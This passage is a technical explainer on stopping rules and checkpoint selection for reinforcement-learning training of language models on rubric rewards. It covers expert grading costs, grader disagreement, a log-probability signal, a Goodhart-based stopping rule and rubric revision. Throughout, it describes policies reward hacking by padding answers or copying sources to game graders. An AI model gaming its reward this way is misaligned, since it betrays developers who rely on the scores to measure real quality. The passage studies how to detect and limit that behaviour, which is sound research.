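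How much computing early stopping can save depends on the run. Each main run by Mahmoud and colleagues used 16 GPUs for about a day and a half, roughly 580 GPU-hours. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) used 27,000 GPU-hours for the final run of a model that searches the web and writes research reports. At an assumed $2.50 per GPU-hour, the first comes to about $1,400 and the second to $67,500. The previous section estimated that experts would cost $8,800 to $112,800 for six checkpoints. For a small run, it is cheaper to finish training and then have experts grade all the chosen checkpoints in one shuffled batch. For a large run, grading in rounds during training could save more than it costs.

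### Agreement as a warning

Agreement alone is not enough to decide whether to stop training. It can fall while the policy improves. In the earlier example, agreement dropped from 90% to 79% even though the policy had come to give good answers more than twice as often. Agreement can also hold steady while the outputs get worse in a way the rubric leaves out.

Both decisions should therefore depend on the experts' overall grades, which come closest to what the team wants to improve. Agreement is more useful for deciding when to ask experts for a comparison. In the example with padded answers, the grader's errors grew from the start of training, while the share of good answers peaked later. When false positives per 100 criteria start to rise, the team can ask experts to compare the current checkpoint with the best earlier one, and stop training if the experts clearly prefer the earlier one.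 Some faults, such as a medical policy starting to recommend dangerous doses, justify stopping at once, whatever the average grade.

### What following the reward costs

In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training grader's reward peaked at the last checkpoint or within 25 steps of it, so a team watching that reward would have had no reason to stop earlier. For the two medical runs, GPT-4.1's HealthBench grades show what the team would have lost by keeping the last checkpoint.

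| Step | Weak training grader | Strong training grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | **0.293** | 0.303 |
| 300 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 350 | 0.285 | **0.319** |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

Keeping the last checkpoint loses about a fifth of the gain with the weak grader, but only 3% with the strong one. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang et al.) reports a similar peak near step 240, as scored by its reference model.

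The best checkpoint also depends on how the team measures quality. The strong-grader run peaked at step 350 on HealthBench, which adds up rubric points. But the panel of models, judging without a rubric, preferred the untrained policy to that run's last checkpoint. A team should choose its measure before it sees the curves, or it may be tempted to pick the one that favors the checkpoint it already likes.

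### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier models on every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a measure that needs no grader. The self-internalization gap compares how the policy writes with and without the rubric in view:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy gives these answers with the rubric in view.
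3. Remove the rubric and calculate the same average for the same answers.
4. Subtract the figure with the rubric from the figure without it, and average over all the answers.

Δ = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

Δ is normally negative, and −Δ estimates the KL divergence per token between answering with the rubric and answering without it. If Δ is −0.2, a typical token is about 82% as likely without the rubric as with it (e^−0.2). Δ moves toward zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. When Δ stops rising, the policy has probably stopped improving by the rubric's standard.

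Within each of the four runs, Δ had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's reward. That is less impressive than it sounds, because two curves that both climb early in training will correlate strongly even if they peak at different times. The location of the peak is a better test. Δ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward in every run, and results were similar when the team repeated the medical run with the weak grader on larger policies:

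| Policy size | Panel's reward peaked at step | Δ peaked at step |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 250 | 250 |
| 14 billion | 200 | 200 |
| 32 billion | 400 | 325 |

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest Δ lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward in these runs, while choosing the one with the highest training reward lost 0.45% to 1.81%. These percentages appear to be points on a 100-point scale. The smallest policy gained about 13 points in training, so even choosing by training reward lost little by the panel's standard. That policy's exact match at step 250 also involves some luck, because the panel's reward is nearly flat there. The paper elsewhere gives it as 0.3789 at step 250 and 0.3792 at step 350.

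Δ could also approach zero because the policy gets worse at using a rubric it can see. The team checked this in the weak-grader runs by having the panel grade the answers the policy wrote with the rubric in view. In medicine, these answers scored between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout, compared with at most 0.38 for answers written without the rubric, so the policy did not get worse at using it.

The measure's main weakness is that nobody has compared it with expert grades. The evidence for it comes from the panel, which the team tested against experts only on answers from GPT-4 models. Δ also can't show that a rubric leaves something out. In the medical run with the strong grader, Δ kept improving up to the last checkpoint, but the panel ranked that checkpoint below the untrained policy when judging without a rubric. The team also found each peak by looking back over the whole curve. During a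 run, a developer would have to wait for several checkpoints without a new high before concluding that the peak had passed.

### A stopping rule with a guarantee

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that provably avoids the decline predicted by Goodhart's law, provided the developer knows roughly how wrong the reward is.

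They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. For a single prompt, with whole answers as the actions, this is just the share of each kind of answer. The average reward is then a slope over the space of possible policies, and the true objective is another slope. The angle θ between their uphill directions measures how wrong the reward is. The rule is to stop when

(gain in reward) / (distance the policy moved) < sin θ × (steepest possible gain per unit of distance)

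To see why, let φ be the angle between the policy's movement and the reward's uphill direction. The left side divided by the steepest gain is cos φ. The true objective's uphill direction could be up to θ further from the policy's movement, and in that case the true objective falls if φ + θ is more than 90°, or equivalently if cos φ < sin θ.

The earlier example with padded answers illustrates the rule. Good answers score 0.8, padded ones 1.0 and the rest 0, but only good answers have any true value. Here the policy follows steepest ascent on the expected score, so its path differs from the one in the earlier table.

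| | Good | Padded | Rest | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.34 |
| No worthless answers left to remove | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.90 |
| End | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |

At first the policy's reward rises at the steepest possible rate. Once the answers that earn nothing are gone, the policy can increase its reward only by replacing good answers with padded ones, and the gain per unit of distance drops to 19% of the steepest rate. The angle θ is about 71°, which gives a threshold of sin 71°, or 0.95, so the rule stops the policy at 50% good answers. If the developers had wrongly believed that θ was at most 10°, the threshold would have been 0.17, and training would have continued until every answer was padded.

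If the upper limit on θ is valid, the rule stops training before any objective within that angle can start to fall. If the gain per unit of distance also shrinks steadily during training, the stopping point has the best worst-case result of any point along the run. Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small simulated tasks, such as finding a path through a grid, where they knew the true objective exactly. The true objective eventually fell in 19.3% of experiments without the rule and in none with it. However, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type of task.

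Nobody can list every possible answer from a language model, so developers would have to estimate both the distance and the angle. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that expert judgment could supply the angle, but experts can grade only answers that the policy has already produced, while the angle also depends on answers it may produce later. They also propose using the rule to decide when to collect more expert grades, which is more practical. A good time to collect them is when the reward gained per unit of change in the policy is falling sharply.

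### Limits on drift

Cruder options are to stop training at a fixed KL divergence from the starting model or to subtract a KL penalty from the reward throughout. Neither requires measuring the grader's error, but the right limit depends on that error. All four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues used the same KL penalty, and the policies trained with the weak grader still declined late in training by the panel's standard.

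A tight limit can also prevent real improvement. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* compares a 4-billion-parameter policy trained for 200 steps with and without a KL penalty. Claude Sonnet 4 marked 23.3% of rubric items as satisfied with the penalty and 29.7% without it. The researchers read the plans for signs of reward hacking and noticed none, but experts did not grade these versions.

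A sensible limit is the largest divergence at which experts have already checked the grader. When training reaches it, the team has a reason to pause and collect new expert grades, and could raise the limit if the results are good.

### How one team chose its checkpoint

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* also used disagreement between graders to choose a checkpoint. The team chose step 100, shortly before the training grader's scores began to diverge from Claude Sonnet 4's. For every rubric item, each grader also listed which of seven general guidelines the plan broke, which showed where the two differed. After about step 140, plans kept getting more specific by the training grader's standard, but Claude Sonnet 4's scores no longer reflected those gains.

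The team made this choice on validation prompts and gave the experts plans for separate test prompts, which kept the selection from inflating the experts' results. But the experts compared the untrained policy only with step 100, so it's unknown whether they would have preferred step 50 or step 150. Quality may still be rising when two graders' scores diverge, so the team may have stopped somewhat early.

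The choice also relied on a model's judgment. When a panel of three models, including Claude Sonnet 4, judged which plan was better, its agreement with the experts' consensus had a kappa of only 0.297. Averages over hundreds of plans are more reliable than single comparisons, but only if the model's errors don't change during training. According to the paper, developers of frontier models would need human experts for these steps, because no stronger model would be available.

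### Choosing among noisy expert grades

In this invented example, experts read 50 answers from each of five checkpoints and give each answer an overall grade from 1 to 10. If grades have a standard deviation of 1.5, each checkpoint's average has a standard error of 1.5/√50, or about 0.21. For each of the three leading checkpoints, the team then has experts grade 100 answers to new prompts. The team can't see the true averages.

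| Step | True average | First sample | Fresh sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.1 | |
| 150 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| 300 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| 450 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| 600 | 5.3 | 5.2 | |

Step 450 looks best in the first sample, but its lead of 0.3 over step 300 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.9. The first sample is enough to show fairly clearly that steps 0 and 600 are worse than the other three, but not to rank those three.

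The winning checkpoint's average of 6.3 is also too high, because a checkpoint is more likely to come first when sampling error raises its average. If all five checkpoints were equally good, the highest average would overstate the true value by an expected 1.16 standard errors, or 0.25 points.

The fresh sample corrects step 450's average to 5.9 and puts step 300 slightly ahead at 6.1. If the team switches to step 300 for that reason, the same selection bias applies, and 6.1 is probably a little high. The fresh grades give an unbiased estimate only for a checkpoint the team chose before seeing them.

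Telling steps 300 and 450 apart reliably would take about 3,500 answers per checkpoint, or fewer if both checkpoints answer the same prompts. That would waste expert time, because a wrong choice loses only 0.1 points. The team can decide on other grounds, such as which checkpoint has fewer serious faults or fewer false positives. When overall grades are this close, the measured disagreement is a reasonable tiebreaker.

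Noise is a bigger problem for stopping. With 50 separate answers per checkpoint, a policy that truly gains 0.1 points between two checkpoints will appear to get worse 37% of the time. A team that stopped at the first drop would end many runs that were still improving. A drop is a reason to grade more answers from both checkpoints before deciding whether to stop.

### Changing the grader, the rubric or the starting point

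Stopping can only save the best policy that a flawed reward has produced so far, and a better reward may produce a better policy. In the HealthBench table above, the last checkpoint trained with the strong grader scored 0.316, while the weak-grader run peaked at 0.293, so no stopping rule could have closed the gap. A stronger grader costs more to run, though, and it doesn't fix omissions in the rubric.

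Developers can also revise the rubric during training. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers to each prompt before every update. One answer in each pair comes from the current policy and the other from an earlier version. o3-mini turns the differences into about eight new weighted criteria. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 33.6 on held-out science and math rubrics, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader. Its score rose to 39.2 after training with the original human-written rubrics alone and to 41.5 with this method.

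The paper also proves that the error in a policy's update is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. The proof assumes the grader marks the existing criteria correctly. If the grader often marks a new criterion wrongly, adding that criterion could do more harm than good. To choose the grader, the team collected human marks on answers to 1,000 prompts. Those marks cover only the original criteria, so they don't show how accurately the grader applies the new ones.

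Shao and colleagues have GPT-4.1 write new criteria at each step, including penalties for tricks such as copying sources word for word to score well on citations. They keep only the new criteria whose marks vary most between answers to the same prompt. This removes criteria that every answer meets, but it can favor badly graded ones. If marks are either 0 or 1, a criterion that the grader marks at random has a standard deviation of 0.5. An accurately marked criterion that 10% of answers fail has a standard deviation of 0.3, so it would rank lower.

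When a rubric changes during training, the same answer can earn different rewards at different steps, so the reward curve no longer shows progress on a fixed scale. A team that revises its rubric needs a fixed set of criteria for comparing checkpoints. The evaluations in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* used fixed criteria.

Another option is to correct the reward and train again from an earlier point. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied this with learned reward models in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each of four rounds, they collected preferences on the latest policy's answers, retrained the reward model and trained the policy again. The preferences came from a larger reward model instead of human labelers, and the policy had only 410 million parameters. Over-optimization shrank with each round but never disappeared, and most of the improvement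 came in the first three rounds.

Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from a later point often failed to recover from early over-optimization. Something similar could happen in rubric training with GRPO. If all sixteen answers to a prompt contain the same padding, a new penalty for padding lowers all their rewards equally and has no effect on the policy update. Rolling back to a checkpoint where only some answers have the fault would avoid this, although Wolf and colleagues did not test rubric rewards.

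Each of these changes requires some new expert grading:

| Change | Expert grades that remain useful | New grades needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger grader, same rubric | All grades of saved answers | Answers from the policy trained with the new grader |
| New or reworded criteria | Overall grades, and verdicts on unchanged criteria | Verdicts on the changed criteria, for old and new answers |
| Rollback and retraining | Grades up to the checkpoint where training restarts | Answers from the new run |

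When a team builds a new grader or rubric from the faults that experts found, the experts need to grade some answers that played no part in the revision. Testing it only on the answers that revealed those faults would make it look better than it is.
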